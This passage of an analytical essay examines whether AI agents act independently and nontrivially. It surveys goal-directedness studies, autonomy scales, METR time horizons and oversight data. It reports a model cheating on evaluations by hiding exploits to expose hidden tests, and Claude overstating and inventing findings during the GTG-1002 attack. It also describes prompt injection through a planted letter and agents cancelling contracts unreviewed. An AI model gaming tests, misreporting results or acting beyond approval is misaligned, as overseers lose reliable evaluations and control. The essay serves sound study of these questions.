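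A sceptic could reply that the model is imitating the thousands of emails about cancellation fees in its training data. Imitation would be less likely if the rules were stranger, for example if the letter said that the mill pays customers $10,000 to leave.

### "Wanting" and long tasks

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, makes a bolder claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He uses "wants" in a behaviourist sense, without any claim about feelings. In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

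Soares argues that wanting in this sense is more or less the same thing as being able to complete long tasks. Plans keep meeting setbacks, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would seldom reach its original target. A system that reliably completes long tasks must therefore keep returning to its target. He adds, admitting that he gives even less argument for this, that the target need not be what people trained the system to pursue or asked it for. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting things like good meals and friends who admire them instead, and they invented birth control.

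One commenter replies that this changes the meaning of "want" halfway through. If a model finds clever ways to get X when you ask for X, you can change what it wants by asking for something else. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that. Another describes an AI working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour's work by how promising it looks. It might learn to do whatever the rater will like in the next hour, and the project could succeed without the AI ever aiming at the final result. A third commenter thinks that wanting comes in degrees, and that models with suitable prompts and scaffolds already want things to some extent.

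The first reply seems correct, and it weakens Soares's conclusion more than his premise. Persistence despite obstacles is observable, and it can be dangerous even when the target came from a prompt, because the obstacle may be a security barrier the operator wanted to keep. But such persistence doesn't imply that the system has a target its operators can't change.

### Measuring goal-directedness

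Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something narrower: how fully a model uses the abilities it has to pursue a goal it has been given. Plain task performance doesn't reveal this, since a weak model may be doing its best. Their score corrects for ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

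A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, and picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring skills would let it reach 17.4 cm but it builds 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2 ÷ 2.4, or 0.5.

The researchers tested each ability separately to estimate how well a model would do if it used its abilities fully. They asked the model to measure a single block, recorded its errors, and then simulated thousands of towers built by a model that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The measuring tool was noisy, so a careful model had to measure each block several times. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and build those towers while some moves went wrong at random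 and Wikipedia excerpts appeared as distractions.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even though the four main tasks used at most five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

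These results don't describe current systems. The models are well over a year old, their only scaffold was a basic loop, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the environment's responses. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may have skipped measurements for that reason, which would make it less committed to the block task but wouldn't mean it lacked goals.

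*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends the approach by changing the environment in controlled ways, giving agents several goals, and examining the model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. This could in principle help distinguish an agent that has lost track of its goal from one that still represents it but fails to act on it.

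A model could score high on all of these measurements without having goals of its own. A high score would still matter for safety, because a system that used everything it had to pursue a goal that wasn't its own could do a lot of damage. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require only partial goal-directedness, because the end doesn't justify every means.

### Does the dispute need an answer?

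Some of these accounts tell an outsider what to look for, and others do not.

| Account | What a system needs | What an outsider could check | Lina's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | To produce and sustain itself, and to act by norms that follow from this | Whether its own activity keeps it in existence | Fails |
| Goddu and colleagues | To be more than a tool that performs people's tasks | They propose no behavioural test | Fails |
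| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | A history, an extendable repertoire and new goals | Whether it keeps and uses memories and adds tools; new goals are harder to identify | Depends on its memory and tools |
| Kenton and colleagues | To adapt if its actions had different consequences | Whether its choices change when the consequences do | Passes if the size of the fee changes its choice |
| Soares | To reach the same outcome despite obstacles | Whether it finds another route when one is blocked | Passes if it keeps finding ways to save money |

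The mill received a cancellation whichever row is right. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish actions, which agents perform, from operations, which are sequences of events that we can interpret as means to an end and that machines can carry out. They consider language models automata, and they say automata can carry out complex operations in the real world "without human supervision or intervention during the process". Someone who objects to calling the cancellation an action can call it an operation and still ask whether it was independent of people and whether it was trivial.

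A sceptic who holds a demanding account should therefore concede that an AI system can make serious changes in the world through a step that no person chose or checked. Goddu and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that their view does not reduce the potential risks of what they call pseudo-agency. Van Lier argues that a chatbot and its user produce text together as a "collaborative agent", with the user in charge. That description fits Lina polishing a complaint with a model's help much better than it fits the case where the email goes out while she is asleep.

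A system can cause harm without having goals. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a person in a conversation can catch a model's mistakes, but that mistakes accumulate when the model works without human involvement. If each step of a task has a 98% chance of going right and any error spoils the result, a 35-step task will fail about half the time.

Whether an agent has goals of its own does matter for predicting what it will do next, which was Holbo's worry. If Lina's agent cancelled the contract because she told it to keep costs down, a better instruction should prevent a repeat. If an agent pursued the same unrequested outcome under many unrelated instructions, and even when told not to, it would have a goal of its own in a sense researchers could test. Rewriting the prompt would not be enough to stop it.

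## How independent of people must the action be?

An agent without goals of its own can still take steps that nobody chose, but some people doubt that those steps are independent. Loris Degioanni told Live Science that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, credentials, tools or access. He added that much of what looks like autonomy is just agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them". He still accepts that agents decide how to reach their goals. Someone could take his remark further by tracing the causes of any action back to a person and crediting that person with the action.

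By this standard, no employee acts independently either. Suppose Lina hires a purchasing manager, Omar, gives him the password to her mailbox and tells him to keep costs down. He then cancels the flour contract. Lina gave Omar his task, credentials and tools, just as she did for the agent. If that makes the agent's cancellation Lina's choice, then Omar's was her choice too. A sceptic could reply that Omar, unlike the agent, was free to turn the job down. But that difference concerns whether he has goals of his own, not who chose to cancel the contract.

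Degioanni is right about the blanks in instructions, but employers leave blanks too, and we call it discretion when an employee fills one in. Independence is therefore relative to a particular choice, and we have to specify which choice we mean before we can judge whether an action was independent. If Lina tells Omar to leave the mill and find a cheaper supplier by Friday, she has made the decision to leave, and Omar decides only which supplier to use, even if he announces both decisions in one email.

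### Initiation, direction and supervision can come apart

Each of the three kinds of independence can occur without the other two:

- Initiation only: a heartbeat starts Lina's agent every Monday at six. It copies her standard flour order into an email and waits for her to press "send". Nobody triggered that Monday's activity, but Lina wrote the order and approves it.
- Direction only: Lina asks the agent to reduce her flour bill. It suggests a joint order with two rival bakeries, which had never occurred to her, and she reads the email before it goes out.
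- Supervision only: Lina writes a notice about holiday opening hours and tells the agent to send it to all 400 of her contacts. It does so without showing her the individual messages.

The holiday notice seems harmless because Lina had already decided what it would say. A lack of supervision matters more when the agent has made a choice or can make a mistake that a person would have caught.

For the dispute about language models, an action should count as independent if the agent had both independence of direction and independence of supervision over the same consequential choice. In that case, no person decided that this particular thing should happen. Independence of initiation makes the case more striking but isn't necessary.

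To supervise an agent's step, a person needs to see what it is, have time to judge it, and be able to stop it. Someone who clicks "approve" 200 times an hour without reading hasn't reviewed anything. Everett Lupton, an attorney quoted by Live Science, says nobody can keep track of every action when an advanced agent makes many decisions in a short time. Laws that require human oversight face the same difficulty.

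### Must the action be unauthorised?

A forbidden action is good evidence of independence of direction, because people rarely choose what they have forbidden. If Lina tells an agent never to cancel a contract without asking her, and it cancels one without asking, she almost certainly didn't choose the cancellation.

This evidence can mislead, however. A rival bakery could use what security researchers call prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a letter that the agent reads and obeys. The result would then be the rival's choice rather than Lina's. And if the action lacked only a third party's permission, the operator may have chosen it, as the burglar with the crowbar did.

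An action can also be independent without being disobedient. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. An agent with broad authority could follow every rule and still do many things that nobody chose.

### What the published scales measure

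*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's role in each, and illustrates them all with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them. A consultant gives feedback and preferences but may be unable to take over. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

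This scale covers direction and supervision, but not initiation, because every level starts with a user's request. It also measures independence from the user, who may not be human, since Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI. An agent that consults its user before every step would rank low even if that user were a second agent and no person saw any of the steps.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by letting it try a set of tasks alone, then adding help until it reaches a chosen success rate. If the required rate is 80%, an agent that succeeds 55% of the time alone, 70% with an approver and 85% with a consultant would be at the consultant level. This procedure measures how much help the agent needs, so putting a more capable model into the same design could raise the agent's level, even though the framework is meant to keep autonomy separate from capability.

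Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars:

- L0: a factory arm repeats fixed movements even if the part it should be handling is missing.
- L1: a grammar checker suggests corrections.
- L2: a robot vacuum cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles.
- L3: a surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.
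- L4: a warehouse robot runs continuously, but supervisors can override it.
- L5: a digital agronomist manages planting and harvests, and revises its own long-term strategy, without human oversight.

Mirsky assumes that every agent above L0 keeps to a "persistent mission", a set of objectives it is meant to achieve. So even L5 doesn't require an agent to choose its own mission.

Applying these levels takes judgment. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, run shell commands and manage files on their own. It places them at L2 because they can't reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence and hand it back to their owner. They therefore rank below a surgical robot that stops and calls a surgeon. This ranking makes sense if autonomy means being fit to work alone, but not if it means acting without people, because an agent that doesn't know when to stop will probably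 take more unreviewed steps than one that does.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, use three dimensions instead of levels. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails. Only the third dimension, independent operation, is about independence from people. It is how far the system proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.

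Boddy and Joseph want to measure these properties from a model's internal activity using probes, simple statistical models each trained to detect one property. They also propose "agency sliders", which would adjust that activity to increase or decrease each property. They have not yet validated the method, and someone would still have to decide which training examples show high or low independence.

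| Scale | What it rates | Kind of independence covered | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The role a design leaves to the user | Direction and supervision | Which role fits mixed behaviour, and what success rate to require |
| Mirsky | Who has control, and when it changes hands | Mostly supervision, with some direction | Whether the agent recognises its own limits |
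| Boddy and Joseph | Tendencies inside the model | Direction and supervision, through independent operation | Which examples to train the probes on |

Trumpler and colleagues criticize existing scales for sorting agents into discrete classes and relying on subjective judgment. They propose a continuous score for each task, based on delegation, consultation and collaboration. In a simulated beer supply chain, they found only a weak link between this score and costs. More autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain and harmed those near the end, which gives some support for treating autonomy and capability as separate properties.

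In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that runs an agent for impact and oversight, without running the agent. The code can show whether there is an approval step, but not whether the person approving reads what they approve.

Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Agents may still have acted independently, because full autonomy usually means doing everything without oversight, while the dispute is about whether an agent has done even one consequential thing without oversight. An agent at L2 could do that.

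### Granger autonomy

In *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, Anil Seth (2007) proposed counting a system as autonomous if adding its own past to the past of its surroundings improves predictions of its future. He adapted this measure from Granger causality, a statistical method from economics for testing whether one series of measurements helps to forecast another.

To apply it to Lina's agent, we could record how many emails the agent sends each hour, along with how many letters and instructions it receives. We would then make two sets of predictions of its emails, one from the past letters and instructions alone, and one that also uses the agent's own past emails. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, give the formula, which for a single quantity is:

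autonomy = ln(error variance without the system's own past ÷ error variance with it)

The error variance is the average squared prediction error after removing any constant error. If it is 4 when the prediction leaves out the agent's own past and 1 when it includes it, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If including the agent's past doesn't improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and the score is 0. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) tested the measure on simulated predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased their autonomy.

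A pendulum clock scores very well because the pendulum's last few positions predict almost perfectly where it will be in half a second, and nothing else in the room helps to predict it. If including those positions cuts the error variance from 4 to 0.01, the clock scores ln 400, or about 6. The heartbeat that starts Lina's agent would score well for the same reason. An agent that writes only when a letter arrives would score close to 0, even if nobody chose what it wrote, because the letters predict when it writes. A system that behaves completely at random would also score 0.

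An agent's score also falls to 0 if it has a copy that always does the same thing and we treat that copy as part of the agent's surroundings, because the agent's own past then adds nothing. Barrett and colleagues solve this by scoring the agent and its copy together.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) objects that Granger causality isn't strict causation and that the result depends on the regression method. The result also depends on which records are used. If Lina sends the agent instructions every morning through an unrecorded channel, their regularity could look like the agent's own. The measure detects activity that continues by itself, which is closest to independence of initiation, but it can't show who chose to cancel the contract.

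### Prompt ablation

Prompt ablation suits the dispute better than observation alone because the tester varies or removes an instruction, runs the agent many times, and records whether the choice persists.

The tester should keep the agent's goal and remove whatever favours the particular way the agent reached it. Removing the goal itself gives a useless result. Without "keep costs down", Lina's agent would probably stop cancelling contracts, but it would also stop doing almost everything else. Omar wouldn't cancel contracts either if nobody had given him a job, so such a test would only repeat the regress objection.

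Suppose Lina tells the agent, "Keep costs down. We can always buy flour elsewhere." The agent could renegotiate, order less flour or cancel the contract, and the second sentence hints at cancelling. If the agent cancels in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 55 of 100 without it, the hint explains little of the choice. If it cancels in only 5 without the hint, Lina largely suggested the choice. The tester should also reword the instruction without changing its meaning, because a model can react to the wording alone. If rewording changes the number of cancellations by as much as 5, the difference between 60 and 55 isn't evidence that the hint mattered.

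Prompt ablation cannot remove the effects of training. A developer might have rewarded the model for finding cheap solutions, and the resulting habit could survive any change to the prompt. The tester can vary the cancellation fee to check whether the model cancels regardless of the fee, but even if its choice depends on the fee, that choice may reflect what the developer rewarded. This doesn't mean that the developer chose to cancel Lina's contract, just as teaching Omar to cut costs wouldn't mean that his business school chose to cancel it.

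### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave the agents no task. He ran six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI three times each. Each run had ten cycles. As soon as an agent finished one cycle, the scaffold started the next and gave the agent the history so far. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but generally did not start conversations. They could not act on anything outside the experiment.

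Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agents set themselves projects. One run of OpenAI's o3 designed an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs without being able to run the code.
- In four runs, they did experiments on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong.
- In the other seven, they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

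All the runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all the runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. The prompt was the same throughout, so the difference came from the models or their settings. This is evidence that the agents had independence of direction over their topics. But there were only three runs per model, and Szeider used settings that made the models' choices of tokens much less random than usual. He set GPT-5's randomness to zero, which makes its consistency weaker evidence. Grok 4 had the same setting, though, and produced all three patterns.

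The evidence that the agents initiated their activity independently is weaker. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the instruction that it must "proactively choose what to explore". The agent could therefore choose its topic but was instructed to be active, and the scaffold restarted it whether or not it had anything to do. The operator's replies also influenced some runs. One Gemini agent chose emergence as its first topic after its operator said the purpose was to observe "what emerges" when an agent has freedom. The agents' reliance on the operator ranged from an average of 8.3 messages per run for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.7 for o3.

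None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the session. This is mildly reassuring about these 2025 models, but they had little opportunity to do anything worrying in ten cycles without access to the outside world.

### How closely people supervise agents in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest stretches, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Time is a rough measure of independence, since a faster model can make the same choices in less time.

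Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues that being in a position to intervene when it matters is effective oversight.

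That may be true for software, where people can test and undo most changes. But watching differs from approving a step in advance, and it doesn't help once an email has been sent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

About 73% of the calls in the sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and the other 27%, or about 270,000 calls, had no apparent human involvement. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's manual checks found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, but rarely missed involvement that was there. The true share without a person in the loop may therefore be higher. But Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's output later, or whether a call was part of a test. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on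 the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

The study also found evidence of activity that no person had triggered. One group of calls checked the health of computer systems during heartbeats. Claude gave these an average of 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 out of 10 for risk. Heartbeats were therefore already starting agents in ordinary use by early 2026, though it seems mostly for routine jobs. Another group, which executed cryptocurrency trades, scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

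### Counting human decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign

Another way to measure supervision is to count the points at which people made a decision. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

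The percentage is a poor measure of independence because it gives every step the same weight. An agent could carry out 99 of the 100 steps in a burglary while a person made the decision to break in. By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. The model had considerable independence in choosing techniques, and nobody reviewed most of its individual steps, but people kept control of the most consequential choices.

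Some security researchers doubted that the model had done as much as Anthropic reported. Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces, such as internet addresses and samples of malicious code, that outsiders needed to check its account. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could get them to do. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. People had to check such claims, and the count of four to six critical decisions may not include that work. If the doubters are right, the model did less of the technical work than Anthropic thought, but people picked the thirty targets in either case.

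## When is an action more than trivial?

In the GTG-1002 attacks, the few decisions that people kept mattered more than the many routine steps they left to the model. Most people would agree about that case, but it is harder to say in general what makes a step matter. Machines acted without human involvement long before language models existed, and almost nobody takes them as evidence that software can act on its own in a worrying sense. Anyone who sets a threshold for nontrivial action has to exclude those machines or explain why they count.

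### Thermostats, scripts and the Morris worm

A thermostat turns on a boiler while the household is asleep, and a script backs up a company's files every night. Both fit what Lassiter and Bent call a reactive architecture, a set of rules that each pair a situation with a response. A purely reactive system can act only in situations that somebody fully considered beforehand.

An action can have large effects and still be trivial. Thermostats and backup scripts look trivial because little depends on any one thing they do, but the Morris worm was a trivial program with large effects. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it in November 1988. The small program copied itself from one computer to the next by four routes: a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program that gave out information about users, a feature that let users of one computer log in to another without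 a password, and guessed passwords. By the usual estimate, it infected around 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

Morris designed the worm to check whether each computer already had a copy. He worried that administrators would set their machines to falsely report one, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having a copy. That was far too often, and copies piled up until many machines slowed to a halt. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

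Large effects are not enough to make an action nontrivial. Nobody started or approved the Morris worm's individual infections, and Morris didn't pick most of the machines or want them to crash. But the worm had few options. Morris had worked out all four routes in advance, and the worm could not infect a machine where none of them worked.

So "nontrivial" has to cover the choice as well as the effect. The effect must matter to somebody, and the choice must be one that no rule written in advance for that situation would have produced. This differs from independence of direction, which is about who chose rather than how much there was to choose. A language model is a fixed program too, but nobody who trained the model in Lina's agent wrote a rule for what to do when a mill raises its prices, whereas Morris wrote the worm's rules.

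### Six candidate measures

Each of the following measures captures part of what people mean by "nontrivial", and each goes wrong somewhere.

| Measure | A case it classifies well | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task for a skilled person | Repairing a large payment system takes an expert days; switching on a boiler takes a second | Cancelling the flour contract takes Lina two minutes but could leave her without flour |
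| Number of dependent steps | Debugging, where each fix reveals the next problem, ranks above a single correction | A payroll script with 40 steps in a fixed order ranks above the cancellation |
| Recovery from unforeseen obstacles | The mill's mailbox is full, and an agent finds another way to reach the owner; a script stops | An agent deletes Lina's customer records at the first attempt, so there is nothing to recover from |
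| Effect on third parties | Cancelling an order affects the mill; sorting Lina's folders affects nobody else | The Morris worm affected thousands of strangers |
| Reversibility | Nobody can take back a customer list once it is public; anyone can delete a draft | Nobody can unsend a thank-you email either |
| Unpredictability from the instruction | "Keep costs down" doesn't tell you to expect a joint order with rival bakeries | An agent answers the mill in limericks |

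No single measure is enough, because third-party effects and reversibility describe an action's effect, while the other four describe the choice or the work behind it. The two measures of effect work better combined into one: how much trouble it would be for the people affected to put things back as they were. The thank-you email then scores zero, because nobody needs it undone. The cancellation might take Lina a few phone calls to reverse, or much more trouble if the mill has already promised her flour to someone else.

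Among the measures of choice, recovery from an obstacle is the hardest for a script to pass, provided the obstacle is unforeseen. A tester can ensure this by adding the obstacle after the operator has finished setting up the agent.

A tester can use predictability to judge an action even when nothing goes wrong. Before the run, the tester could show ten people the instruction, the supplier's letter and the list of tools, and ask each to write down the five things the agent is most likely to do. They should predict steps rather than consequences, since Morris wrote every step of his worm and still failed to predict the damage. If seven of the ten write "cancel the contract" and the agent cancels it, the choice was fairly obvious but its effect was serious, so the cancellation is a borderline case.

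### How METR computes a time horizon

Researchers have measured length far more thoroughly than the other five. The best-known figures come from the nonprofit METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

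METR then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. One way to write it is:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

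Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on one-hour tasks, 67% on two-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore 1 hour. If b were 2, the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would rise to 2 hours.

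A 4-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

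METR also excludes work that is long only because it combines many independent tasks. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is different because you can't understand the later problems without knowing what you have already tried. METR's measure of length therefore takes some account of whether steps depend on each other.

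METR's time horizons indicate how difficult a task an agent could complete if it acted in a way nobody wanted. They don't measure independence, because METR assigns every task, and they don't measure effects on anyone outside the test.

### Where the horizons stand

In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the gains mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If so, longer horizons are also indirect evidence that models recover better from obstacles.

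Newer models then began to exceed what the tests could measure reliably. Most of the tasks behind the original figures had taken people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR (2026) revised the suite in January and re-estimated its figures for 14 models, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human completion times. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

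Cheating caused a separate problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Its estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
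|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do the assigned work, but less so when testing whether it can do something nobody asked for. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. This was difficult and against the task's rules, although its effects stayed inside an evaluation.

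Later evaluations relied less on a single number. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

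*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they are weaker evidence than METR's own numbers for earlier models.

The figures are much lower for real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Task length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular task.

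In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such company data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do on real research. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software can score them. He is probably right, and METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. But part of the gap may come from how METR measures task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and a job that takes an experienced employee three hours could take a newcomer much longer.

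Although the size of the gap matters a great deal for forecasts, it hardly affects whether the agents' actions count as trivial. Even by the lower figures, agents complete nearly half of a set of research tasks that each take a person two to four hours, which is well beyond what a thermostat or the Morris worm could do.

### Autonomy as a ceiling on complexity

The time humans take on a task is a questionable measure of its difficulty because it also depends on how able the humans are. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* and count steps instead. They define an agent's autonomy as the highest task complexity at which its success rate meets a chosen threshold.

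Counting the steps means grouping the clicks and keystrokes in the log of an agent's run into larger actions with a purpose, such as changing the fonts in a presentation. A task's complexity is the number of these actions at the finest level of grouping. Suppose an agent succeeds on 92% of two-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks. Its autonomy level is 4 if the success threshold is 80%, and 6 if the threshold is 50%.

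Wang and colleagues checked the count by having a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, and it rated the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. They applied the method to the available logs from 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks contained few tasks above level 6 outside computing, business and office work. Agents succeeded much less often on more complex tasks, even in software engineering, one of the areas where they did best. They did better on self-contained work than on finding information or coordinating with others.

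The measure takes the highest level that meets the threshold, even if the agent falls short at a lower one. If the agent above also succeeded on 81% of eight-step tasks, its level would be 8 despite its 60% success rate on six-step tasks. This could happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents had particular trouble with the simpler tasks that involved finding information or working with others. A safer measure would stop at the first level where the agent falls short.

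A more serious limitation for our purposes is that the method counts steps without measuring how much they depend on one another. A task with 40 unrelated steps would get the same score as one with 40 steps that build on each other. Wang and colleagues say the dependence between steps is hard to estimate from benchmark descriptions.

The benchmarks also underrepresent some consequential choices. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management. Deciding whether to leave a supplier is management work, so these results provide little evidence of how well agents make such decisions.

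### When is it fair to raise the threshold?

Sceptics often raise the standard after a machine meets it, and sometimes they are right to. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. By 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, he had concluded that a machine could play great chess without deep thought. He did not dispute the computer's win, but he gave up chess as a test of intelligence because searching through huge numbers of positions had turned out to be enough to play it well.

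METR's longer tasks are another fair case because, as its February report explains, tasks of 8 hours or less can't measure models that complete most of them. Models' successes on the shorter tasks still count. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations. But a rule that an action is nontrivial only if it takes the judgment to design a useful AI evaluation would exclude most of what skilled people do at work.

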